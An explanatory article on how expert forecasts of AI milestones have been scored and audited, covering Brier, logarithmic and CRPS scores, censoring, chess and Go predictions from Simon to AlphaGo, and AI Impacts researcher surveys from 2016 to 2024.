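# Expert forecasts of AI milestones: how often they came late, and how they are audited

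## What a late forecast is and how forecasts are scored

Since the 1950s, experts have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would reach milestones such as beating the world chess champion, translating as well as a bilingual person, and proving theorems worth publishing. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and researchers and forecasting organisations have checked them, mostly to find out whether experts expect AI progress later than it comes. The answer depends a good deal on what the checker counts as an error and which errors have become visible so far.

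In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and their median answer was 2027. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reports that all three judges who graded the item thought a program had reached that level in 2019. The program was Pluribus. Facebook AI (2019) announced that July that it had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, including two winners of the World Series main event. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, had produced a median of 2019 for the same item, according to *Atari early*, a note from the survey's makers. The 2022 panel, drawn from authors at the same conferences, was therefore eight years late on an event that had already happened and that the earlier panel had dated correctly.

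### Late, early and unrecognised

A milestone is a stated capability, such as beating the best Go players, that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date. The median date is the year by which a forecaster, or the middle member of a group, gives the milestone a 50% chance. A forecast is late if AI reaches the milestone before that year, and early if the year passes and AI has not reached it. The terms are easy to confuse because a late forecast means AI progressed faster than the forecaster expected.

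Recognition lag is the time experts take to acknowledge a milestone that AI has already reached. By the judges' reckoning, poker was three years into such a lag in 2022, but this is uncertain because respondents may have had different reasons for their answers. Some may never have heard of Pluribus. Others may have known about it but doubted that winning test matches proves a program could win a large tournament. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the computer scientist Michael Wellman, who had no part in the work, called the result "certainly a notable milestone", but that doesn't necessarily mean he thought it met this particular milestone. Still others may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include a solved problem, a possibility that Alexander takes seriously. The error is eight years in every case, so an auditor can't tell from the number alone which explanation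 applies.

A lot therefore depends on resolution, the decision, under stated criteria, on whether and when the event happened. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argue that a forecasting target generally has value only if it is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. The milestone surveys fall somewhat short of that standard. In 2016 AI Impacts asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone can be met without anyone demonstrating it. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a similar survey in 2019 but asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", to make the grading more objective.

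Graders still disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone for Atari video games as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind published its program Agent57. Three years later, Alexander still counted it as unmet, and so did Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 survey. The 2016 panel's median date of 2026 was six years late if Agent57 counts, but if it doesn't, there was no error to record as of 2023.

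### What a forecaster can state, and how to score it

The simplest forecast is a single date. Its score is the signed error in years, which is the median date minus the date the milestone was reached. This error is plus eight for the 2022 poker answer and zero for the 2016 one. The average of the signed errors over many milestones shows whether forecasts tend to be late or early. To measure the typical size of the error, an auditor has to drop the signs before averaging, because otherwise a forecast ten years late and another ten years early would average to zero.

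A single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 round of the AI Impacts surveys and argues against reporting the median year on its own. He prefers to say that experts give the full automation of tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a 55-year span that can't be seen from the median of 2073 alone.

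The median forecast also depends on how the question is asked. The survey asked half its respondents for the year by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance that it would be reached within a fixed number of years. The second group tends to give later forecasts. For the automation of retail sales, Adamczewski finds that the typical respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance by 2043, whereas about 85% of those asked for a year named 2043 or earlier. Levermore checked ten milestones from the 2016 survey for the same effect and found it in five, a tie in three and the reverse in two.

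A survey's forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each 2016 respondent's answers, took the median of the curves' parameters, and got mid-2021 for poker, where the plain median is 2019. The same survey therefore gives a forecast that was exactly on time using the plain median and two years late using the fitted curves.

Many forecasting questions fix the date and ask for a probability instead: how likely is it that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2030? Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the milestone fell in time and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is

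(p − y)²

and an auditor averages it over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. (Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which causes a fair amount of confusion.) The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With natural logarithms, 50% on the actual outcome costs 0.69, 10% costs 2.30 and 1% costs 4.61. Somebody who said 0% pays an infinite penalty, while on the Brier score the same person pays 1.

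Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, mention that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score. They also warn that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. For example, suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster had given them probabilities of 95% and 1%, while another had given each 25%. The first forecaster has the better (lower) mean Brier score, 0.49 against 0.56, but the second has the better mean logarithmic score, 1.39 against 2.33. An auditor who thinks the worst mistake in AI forecasting is to give almost no chance to something that then happens has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, which penalizes that mistake more heavily.

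When a question has a single deadline, a forecast that was very nearly right can get the same bad score as if the event had never happened. Zhang and colleagues give the example of somebody who says a year ahead that an event will probably happen by 7 July 2020, and it happens on 14 July.

Sometimes forecasters predict a score rather than a date, such as the best result any AI system will have on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by the end of next year. The error is then in points, and a score that is too low corresponds to a date that is too late, since in both cases the forecaster expected slower progress. Converting points into years requires knowing how fast scores on the benchmark were rising, because a shortfall of ten points can be three months of progress or three years.

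Interval forecasts, such as 2025 to 2040 with 80% confidence, are checked for coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. The 10% and 90% dates in the AI Impacts surveys bound an 80% interval. Alexander calls it a 90% confidence interval, which is right for each end separately but not for the whole interval, because one outcome in ten should come before the earlier date and another one in ten after the later date. Forecasters can reach 100% coverage by giving very wide intervals, such as tomorrow to the year 3000. The usual solution is a score that adds the interval's width in years to a penalty for each year by which the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten points per year.

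A forecaster who states a whole curve, with a probability for every date, gets the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the milestone happens by date x, y is now the date on which it happened, and the term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, the formula is the Brier score for the question "has it happened by x?", summed over every possible x. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2020 to the start of 2030, a colleague puts all of his on the start of 2025, and the milestone happens at the start of 2022. Both median dates are three years too late. His CRPS is 3, because the CRPS of a single-date forecast is the absolute error in years, while hers is 1.73. If the milestone had happened at the start of 2025, he would have scored 0 and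 she would have scored 0.83. CRPS also avoids the near-miss problem, since an event that comes a week late adds at most a week to the score.

### Why an honest probability scores best

Scoring rules change what forecasters say, so a bad rule can spoil the forecasts before anyone audits them. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes q can expect no better score from announcing any other number, and strictly proper if every other number leaves her worse off. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes q and announces p expects a penalty of

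q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero only when p, the probability she announces, equals q, the probability she believes. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of a forecaster whose belief is 0.6. If she announces 0.6, her expected penalty is 0.24. If she announces 0.9 to look decisive, it rises to 0.33.

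The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists it among the improper rules still in common use. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.6 chance of happening expects a score of 0.52 if she reports 0.6 and 0.60 if she reports 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Right-or-wrong marking, with 50% as the line, is less flawed: it is proper, but not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it cannot distinguish forecasts on the same side of the line. If a milestone is reached, forecasts of 1% and 49% are marked equally wrong.

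### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose two people forecast the same AI result. One gives it 9% and the other 25%, and it happens.

- Brier score of the first forecaster: (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83
- Brier score of the second forecaster: (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56

If an event happens, forecasts that gave it a 9% and a 25% chance get logarithmic scores of 2.41 and 1.39 (the negative natural logarithm of each probability). Forecasters gave similar probabilities in a 2022 tournament reviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For four AI outcomes that later happened, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments) gave an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave 24.6%.

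The 25% forecaster did better, but both did worse than someone who said 50%, who would have scored 0.25. The example does not show that either forecaster is badly calibrated. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 9% of the events to which a forecaster gives 9% should happen. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should occasionally see one of those events happen. The event is some evidence in favour of the 25% forecaster, though not a lot, with odds of 25 to 9, or a bit under three to one. Had it not happened, the 9% forecaster would have done better, scoring 0.008 against 0.063 for the 25% forecaster.

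Evidence about calibration accumulates quickly as events are added, provided the events are independent. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 9% to each of ten unrelated events, the chance that four or more happen is a little below 1%. But AI milestones are rarely unrelated. According to Alexander, the judges ruled that a single system, ChatGPT, had satisfied five of the survey's milestones. A forecaster who failed to foresee ChatGPT would miss all five, and an auditor who treats them as separate trials will greatly overestimate the evidence of bad calibration. The samples are also small. Levermore's calibration curve for the 2016 survey had seven milestones at the 50% mark and only one at the 90% mark.

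### Baselines

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts of the 2016 survey. That is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, or the average of 0.33 from picking a random probability for each question. He also calculated how the experts would have scored with different timelines. If they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner, they would have scored 0.29. He cautiously concludes that the experts were fairly accurate and had the general pace about right.

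Giving each of the 32 milestones the same 28% chance is a tougher baseline than giving each 50%. The 28% is nine in 32, because Levermore judged that the experts' forecasts implied about nine milestones would be reached by early 2023. He found that ten had been, and on his verdicts the flat 28% scores 0.216. The experts' 0.21 is about 2% better than that, and about 15% better than the score for a flat 50%. It is therefore decent evidence that the panel knew how fast the field as a whole was moving, but thin evidence that it knew which milestones would be reached. Levermore is more hopeful on the second point. He shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once, got 0.31, and took this as a slight sign that the experts could tell fast areas from slow ones. But the average over all possible shuffles of his rounded forecasts is nearer 0.27. He also rounded most of the experts' probabilities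 down, which probably made their forecasts look a little worse than they were.

For quantities that move over time, such as benchmark scores, the natural baselines are "no change", which repeats today's value, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent line. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin but failed to beat either baseline. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of all participants did better than the individuals, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a famous success for trend extrapolation. In 1995 the textbook authors Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965, extended the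 line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997.

Choosing a baseline can mean taking a side in a dispute about AI. People who think a task needs something only human minds have (human exceptionalism) will see "no change" as the sensible default, while people who think AI is unlike all earlier technologies (AI exceptionalism) will reject a baseline based on how fast those technologies progressed.

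Baselines also help with comparisons between subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The baseline was Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it, and we can't tell which from the scores. The percentage improvement over a baseline, known as a skill score, is improper according to *Forecasting*, so it is better for describing results than for rewarding forecasters.

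### Censoring

Many milestones have still not been reached when an audit ends, so their forecast errors are not yet known. This is called censoring, and it affects late and early forecasts differently.

The six milestones below are invented. A panel made its forecasts in 2020, and an auditor reviews them at the end of 2026. The auditor cannot know the dates after 2026 in the third column.

| Milestone | Median date | Date reached | True error in years | Error visible at the end of 2026 | Stated chance by the end of 2026 |
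|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2024 | +4 (late) | +4 | 40% |
| B | 2028 | 2032 | −4 (early) | none | 40% |
| C | 2030 | 2025 | +5 (late) | +5 | 35% |
| D | 2030 | 2035 | −5 (early) | none | 35% |
| E | 2032 | 2029 | +3 (late) | none | 25% |
| F | 2032 | 2035 | −3 (early) | none | 25% |

The panel has no overall bias, since three forecasts are late, three are early, and the errors sum to zero. But the auditor sees only two errors, both late and averaging four and a half years, and could easily write that the experts were late every time. The auditor could only have seen late errors, because all the median dates lie after 2026. Any milestone reached before the audit makes its forecast late, and the auditor can identify an early forecast only after its median date has passed without the milestone. Even then, the auditor learns only the minimum size of the error. A raw tally of late against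 early forecasts exaggerates lateness whenever most of the median dates are still to come. The effect is strongest for recent surveys with distant median dates, which make up a good part of the material on AI.

An audit can correct for this by counting milestones instead of errors. It adds up the probabilities that the panel gave to each milestone being reached by the audit date, and compares the sum with the number reached. In the table, the probabilities add up to 2.0 and two milestones have been reached, so the forecasts no longer appear late. If the number reached is well above the sum, the panel expected slower progress than occurred, and if it is well below, the panel expected faster progress.

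If a panel gave only median dates, a rougher check is to take the milestones whose median dates have passed and see whether about half were reached by those dates. A question with a fixed deadline avoids the problem because it resolves one way or the other once the deadline passes. The short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had fixed deadlines, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them.

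The specialists consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among their highest priorities, and two audits of the 2016 survey have since compared the number of milestones its forecasts implied with the number reached. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the forecasts implied 3.92 milestones by 1 January 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, and found that two had been reached. Their own 2019 survey implied 1.65, with a range of 0 to 4, and one had been reached. Both panels expected more milestones than were reached, but the differences are well within chance. Thirteen months later, Levermore found that the 2016 forecasts implied about nine milestones and that ten had been reached, with 90% confidence that the true number reached was between 7 and 15. Neither audit supports the claim that the 2016 panel's forecasts were late overall, but with ranges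 this wide, a moderate bias towards early or late forecasts could go undetected.

Counting the milestones reached by a given date avoids the censoring problem but doesn't settle disagreements about which milestones have been reached. Zhang and colleagues counted two by the start of 2022, Atari and poker. Alexander dates four of the survey's milestones to 2021 or earlier: poker, sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, reconstructing a scene from video, and writing simple sorting programs in Python. Only poker is on both lists, though some of the difference may come from the 2019 survey's shorter list, which kept only 18 of the 2016 milestones.

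## Chess and Go

Chess and Go are easier to audit than most AI milestones. Machines reached both milestones years ago, so none of the forecast errors are still censored, and the decisive matches have exact dates and scores. The forecasts are messier because some people named a year, some gave only a deadline, and some said it would never happen.

### The first chess forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, announced four predictions at an operations research meeting in 1957 and published them the next year. The first, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that within ten years a digital computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon and Newell based this on the speed of recent research, which had produced a decent checkers program and several others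 that handled the rudiments of chess. Programmers did not get a machine to follow all the rules of chess until 1958, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), an article by the builders of the chess computer Deep Thought.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. The signed error is −30 years (early) counting from the talk, or −29 counting from the printed paper. Simon preferred a ratio and, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, noted that he had been off by a factor of four, since it took 40 years instead of ten. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

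The forecast arguably never properly resolved. The international chess federation, FIDE, did not let machines hold titles, so read literally, the "unless" clause applied and nothing could have refuted the prediction. Crocker (1997) objected on different grounds in a mailing-list post, arguing that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat Kasparov and that the machine would probably not have got through the preliminary rounds of a world championship. But if the question is when a machine first beat the best human in a match, 1997 is the obvious answer.

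The other famous early forecast came from the AI pioneer John McCarthy in 1968, after he lost a friendly game to David Levy, then the Scottish champion, at a workshop in Edinburgh. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet against it. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written in early 2016, Levy recalls staking £500, more than half a year's salary, against McCarthy and Donald Michie, another AI researcher. He won in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts, and then won a second bet covering five more years. In December 1989 he lost to Deep Thought, four games to nil. *ComputerChess History* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990) describes the defeat as the end of an era in which Levy had taunted the computer-chess community for twenty years.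 McCarthy's deadline was thus 11 years too early, and Levy was a much easier opponent than the world champion.

Levy was right to take the bet, but he later underestimated chess programs. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book", as quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He also doubted that a program would earn the International Master title before the turn of the century. Programs were not eligible for the title, but Hsu and colleagues report that by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters. Levy had given up the science-fiction view by 1979.

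### The 1980s, when the errors split

After the last round of the 1981 North American computer chess championship, participants discussed when a program might become world champion. Craig Stinson reported their answers in the magazine Softline, in an article that the Chess Programming Wiki's *ACM 1981* lists under 1982. At the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players answered a similar question for a book by Levy and the programmer Monroe Newborn. The Edmonton figures below come from the newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). Jay Whitley posted the figures and read the median off the book's list by eye.

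| Forecaster | Made in | Computer champion expected | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | −30 (early) |
| Monroe Newborn, programmer of Ostrich | 1981 | by 1986 | −11 (early) |
| Mike Valvo, chess master | 1981 | about 1991 | −6 (early) |
| The Spracklens, chess programmers | 1981 | about 1996 | −1 (early) |
| Most common view at the 1981 event | 1981 | 2000 or shortly after | +3 or a little more (late) |
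| Ken Thompson, of Bell Laboratories | 1981 | after 2001 | more than +4 (late) |
| Hans Berliner, of the Hitech project | early 1989 | by 1992 | −5 (early) |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, of Deep Thought | 1989 | 1994 | −3 (early) |
| Median of the 43 in Edmonton | 1989 | about 2000 | +3 (late) |
| David Levy | 1989 | 2014 | +17 (late) |
| Jim Adams, of a computing society | 1990 | by 1994 | −3 (early) |
| Robert Hyatt, programmer of Cray Blitz | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | +13 to +23 (late) |

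Berliner's forecast comes from a newspaper column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*, and Adams's from Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990). The table leaves out the people who said never, including a few at the 1981 tournament and at least one in Edmonton. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a 1984 panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human.

Simon and Newell forecast a date 30 years too early, while the typical expert of the 1980s forecast one about three years too late. This shift from optimism to pessimism holds only for the typical expert. Several of the people building the machines were still too optimistic in 1989, though by less than Simon, and others in the field were too pessimistic. Three years is also a small error for a forecast made 16 years ahead, like the common one in 1981.

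Part of the change is arithmetic, because a forecast can't be early by more than the time left before the event. A forecast about chess could be up to 40 years early in 1957 but only eight years early in 1989, and in both years it could be late by any amount. As a milestone approaches, the average error therefore tends to shift towards lateness even if forecasters are no more pessimistic than before. In the Edmonton panel, for example, a few very distant dates raised the mean of the answers that gave a year to 2005, five years later than the median.

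That explanation is incomplete, because some forecasters revised their dates in the wrong direction. In Edmonton, Hyatt had predicted 2000. By 1993 he had spent a couple of years on one problem, the isolated passed pawn, which wins some games and loses others. A human master can usually tell which, but his program could not search deep enough to do so. He concluded that general-purpose chess knowledge would let a machine beat ordinary masters but not Kasparov, and moved his date to between 2010 and 2020. Although he knew the obstacle very well, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

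Other experts were still surprised at the last moment. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later, so Kasparov's forecast was at least 11 years too late. In 1989 he called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!", in an interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. Even in the spring of 1997, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan expected Kasparov to win easily. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he says that the result stunned him and, a few lines later, that there was "an inevitability about the human's defeat". Both remarks may be sincere, since a person can be sure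 of the outcome and wrong about the year, but hindsight bias could also explain the second.

### Which forecast counts?

Levy later claimed a better record than the table shows. In the HuffPost article he says he predicted 1997 in a piece called "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?". According to Whitley's newsgroup post, Levy extended the trend of program ratings in 1986 and got 1994. These may be two accounts of the same article. His answer at Edmonton, which the HuffPost article doesn't mention, was 2014. Depending on which forecast an auditor picks, Levy's date was three years too early, exactly right or 17 years too late.

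Levy was also one of the first to audit these forecasts. Soon after the match, he reviewed two decades of chess predictions in a computer-games journal, setting out who was nearly right and how close they came (Levy, 1997). He compared the predictions with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions that programs examined per second and one from their yearly gain in strength. The review was unusually careful for its time, but several of the predictions he assessed were his own.

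Forecasts can also depend on how the question is worded. When Whitley asked the newsgroup in what year a program would "defeat" the world champion, one reader asked whether he meant a game or a match, and forecast 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match.

### Go

In Go, players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, so the first move has 361 options, against 20 in chess. In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told a reporter that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Go programs were weak enough then to make this somewhat plausible. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes a game from August 1998 in which The Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the time, received a head start of 29 stones. The gap was much smaller by March 2013, when Crazy Stone, a program by the French researcher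 Rémi Coulom, received a head start of four stones and beat a Japanese professional, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria.

That passage comes from a Wired article, "The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win", which Oremus (2016) dates to 12 May 2014 in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*. Coulom estimated at the time that a win without a handicap was about ten years away. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. All three results are in *Computer Go*.

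Measured against the Lee Sedol match, Coulom's forecast was eight years too late and Hut's was at least 81 years too late. Levy had been saying that Go would take until about 2035, which was about 19 years too late, though he had correctly predicted that no program would beat a professional in a match by 1994. Using the Fan Hui match instead adds only a year to each error, and using the Ke Jie match subtracts only a year.

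Coulom's forecast missed by fewer years than Simon's but by a larger factor, which is the measure Simon himself used. Simon said ten years and it took 40, a factor of four, whereas Coulom said ten and it took less than two, a factor of more than five. It would be unfair to single Coulom out, because CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* both report that people had generally expected such a win to be around a decade away.

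All of these Go forecasts predicted that computers would take longer than they did, unlike Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was too early. This pattern is weak evidence, because journalists writing about the game that computers can't win have good reason to quote people who think it will stay that way.

### Human exceptionalism as an argument

Many of the late forecasts, and nearly all of the "nevers", rest on some form of the following argument:

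1. The task needs insight or general intelligence.
2. Machines lack insight and general intelligence.
3. Therefore machines will do the task late, or never.

Alan Turing answered a version of this argument in 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. Turing suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were mostly built for one narrow purpose. This is an objection to the second premise, at least when someone uses it to predict the future, because future machines may not share the limits of today's.

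The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defended the first premise in the 1960s and 1970s by describing how skilled people play chess. He argued that a strong player sees the position as a whole, zeroes in on the part of the board that matters, and only then calculates, rather than working through a list of moves from the start. Dreyfus thought that explicit rules could not capture this perception, which would explain why the programs of the time were so weak.

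In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs might come to do so, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and might well decline a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The forecast has no date, so its error can't be measured in years. But it implies that no machine would beat everyone at chess before machines had general intelligence, and Deep Blue refuted that.

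The argument's first premise fails for chess. Humans need insight to play chess well, but there may be another way to win. Deep Thought listed its possible moves, then the replies to each, and so on for several half-moves, or plies. It scored the final positions and worked backwards to the best first move. According to Hsu and colleagues, programmers discovered in the 1970s that each extra ply added about 200 rating points, and with good pruning each ply meant examining about six times as many positions. Engineers could therefore make a program stronger by making it faster. Deep Thought, rated 2552, examined 750,000 positions per second and Deep Blue 200 million, a difference worth about three plies. The rule of thumb would have put Deep Blue near 3200, but it only narrowly beat a player rated 2820, so each extra ply was probably adding fewer points by then.

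Simon thought that describing Deep Blue as brute force underrated it. He and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata, writing alongside Seirawan, point out that the machine's speed only doubled between its lost match against Kasparov in 1996 and its win in 1997. With four or five serious options per move, doubling the speed adds at most half a ply. Yet every grandmaster who watched saw a marked change in its play, which Simon and Munakata credit to better chess knowledge, especially the ability to weigh pieces differently in different kinds of position. Simon had a stake in this conclusion, since he had spent his career arguing that experts owe their skill to knowledge and selective search. But if he was right, the way Deep Blue improved was closer to human chess than the usual account implies.

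Levy predicted 2035 for Go partly because of the number of moves and partly because Go experts can't say why a move is good. They talk of "better shape", which they recognise but can't define, and Levy didn't see how programmers could write down something that experts couldn't put into words. AlphaGo's developers instead trained the program on a vast number of positions from strong players' games until it could judge positions, and combined this with a look-ahead search. Unlike in chess, the premise that the game called for something like pattern recognition was arguably about right. The premise that machines lacked this ability no longer held, because they had acquired it. A forecaster who had learned from chess only that some tasks have shortcuts could still have been wrong about Go.

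An exceptionalist who predicted every year from 1957 that no computer would become chess champion within ten years would have been right about 30 times in a row. Someone repeating Simon's prediction over the same period would have been wrong every time. The exceptionalist argument is a much weaker reason for saying "never", because a single event can refute that prediction.

Part of Hofstadter's claim also survives, in that winning at chess did not bring general intelligence with it. This counts against the optimists too, since many of them had studied chess because they hoped it would. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, wrote between the two Deep Blue matches that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction, but also that Hofstadter was "profoundly right". Deep Blue could not answer "What is checkmate?", had no idea of strategy and could not learn. On Davis's reading,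 Kasparov won the 1996 match because he could step outside the game, work out where the machine was weak and exploit it. Davis added that his point would stand even if a later machine overcame this ability within chess, as one did the following year.

### The AI effect

Once a machine has won, an exceptionalist can still defend the argument by deciding that the task never needed intelligence. People call this habit the AI effect. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, complained that people who readily call chess masters intelligent can't believe the same of a program. Hsu and colleagues (1990) wrote that many people already argued that a successful chess machine would prove either that thinking can be modelled or that chess doesn't involve thinking.

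The AI effect can hide the error in a forecast that was too late. If someone said in 1985 that a machine would need general intelligence to play championship chess and so wouldn't do it before 2050, Deep Blue's win in 1997 showed that the forecast was at least 53 years too late. But if the forecaster now says that Deep Blue merely calculates and that he meant real chess, he records no error and can apply the same reasoning to the next task with the same confidence.

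MAA's *Where Wetware Still Dominates Hardware* quotes Alan Levinovitz, who wrote the Wired article on Go, as saying that computers can't "win" at anything until they can experience real joy in it. No match result could disprove that claim, but a tournament could have settled Crocker's complaint about Deep Blue.

Still, changing one's mind about what a task measures can be an honest correction. In humans, great skill at chess tends to come with the ability to plan, learn and explain oneself, so it's reasonable to treat it as a sign of those abilities. Deep Blue had the skill without the others. After 1997 it would have been a mistake to keep treating chess as good evidence of general intelligence, and people who stopped were responding to the evidence. Hofstadter's response was "so what?". He says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that Deep Blue plays very good chess,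 but that we learn nothing from that about how people play it. Chabris (1997) judged Deep Blue by its results, and wrote after the match that its performance showed it to be "one of the greatest chess players of all time".

Ken Thompson wrote in May 1990, in the preface to Marsland and Schaeffer's book, of the hope that Go would succeed as a test bed for AI "where chess has failed". The programme of the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), at a major AI conference, lists the researcher David Wilkins as arguing that Go is the better domain. Both statements came at least six years before Kasparov lost, so neither can have been an attempt to explain away his defeat.

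An auditor can accept that chess turned out to measure less than people thought and still mark the forecast as late, because the correction concerns the milestone's meaning rather than its timing. The correction should also change the next forecast. Anyone who concluded that machines had won at chess through a shortcut had a reason to look for one in Go, and some did. ChessBase's *Forget chess* replied to enthusiasts for Go as a test of intuition that a number-crunching solution would probably come first, as it had in chess. That prediction was only half right about the method, but it was a better guide than waiting for machines to become like people. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, Hofstadter eventually acknowledged that the accelerating progress of AI had caught him off guard, "not only myself, but many many people".

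## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

The people who forecast chess and Go mostly did so because a journalist, a magazine or a friendly rival happened to ask them, so it is hard to know how typical they were. AI Impacts reduced this problem by writing to everyone in a defined group, or to a random sample of it. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with a random half of the authors at the same two conferences. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to authors from six venues and offered each respondent $50 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September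 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

The last two columns give the year by which each panel saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
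| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 count comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, which is the journal version of the 2023 paper. The response rate comes from Alexander.

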